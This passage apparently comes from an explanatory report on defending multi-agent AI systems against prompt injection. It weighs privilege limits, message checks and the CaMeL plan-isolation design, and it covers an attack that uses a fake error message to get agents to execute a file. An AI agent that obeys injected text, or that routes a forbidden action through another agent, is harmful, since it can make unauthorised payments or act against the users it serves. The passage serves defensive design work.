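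Limiting each agent's privileges should hold up best against adaptive attacks, because software enforces the limits whatever an agent reads. In these tests, the limits stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool. They don't stop an agent from misusing the tools it has or asking another agent to act for it. The clinic could let only one agent make payments, but it would still have to protect the requests that reach that agent.

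The measured delay looks small. Signing adds 3 milliseconds per message and the text checks add 12, so a job with 15 messages takes 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, longer. False alarms could be a bigger problem, because the text checks wrongly flag 2.3% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, a job with 15 harmless messages has a $1 - 0.977^{15}$, or about 29%, chance of at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report how much ordinary work the system still completed with the defences switched on.

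### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, prevents outside text from determining an agent's actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before passing that data to a tool.

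This would stop Triedman and colleagues' attack, which uses a false error message. If the user asked only to read a file, the plan would contain no step for running it, and nothing in the file could add one. The plan has to fix which actions the agents may take. Fixing only the order of the agents is not enough, because the AutoGen version that did so was as vulnerable as the others.

The drawback of a fixed plan is that agents often need to change it. Triedman and colleagues point out that multi-agent systems get much of their value from responding to unexpected results, and a real error would stop a fixed plan just as a false one would. Developers also have to write and maintain the rules about which data may go where. The design doesn't ensure that the data is true, either, so a false delivery date could still enter the order.

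The clinic could apply the idea to the link between its supplier-facing agent and its payment agent. The first agent would negotiate freely but send the second only a supplier number, a quantity and a price, which software would check against the list of approved suppliers and the $9 ceiling. A field that accepts only numbers can't carry an injected command. The wholesaler could still persuade the first agent to accept a price of $9 for gloves worth $7, and the clinic would lose useful free text, such as a warning that a batch had been recalled.
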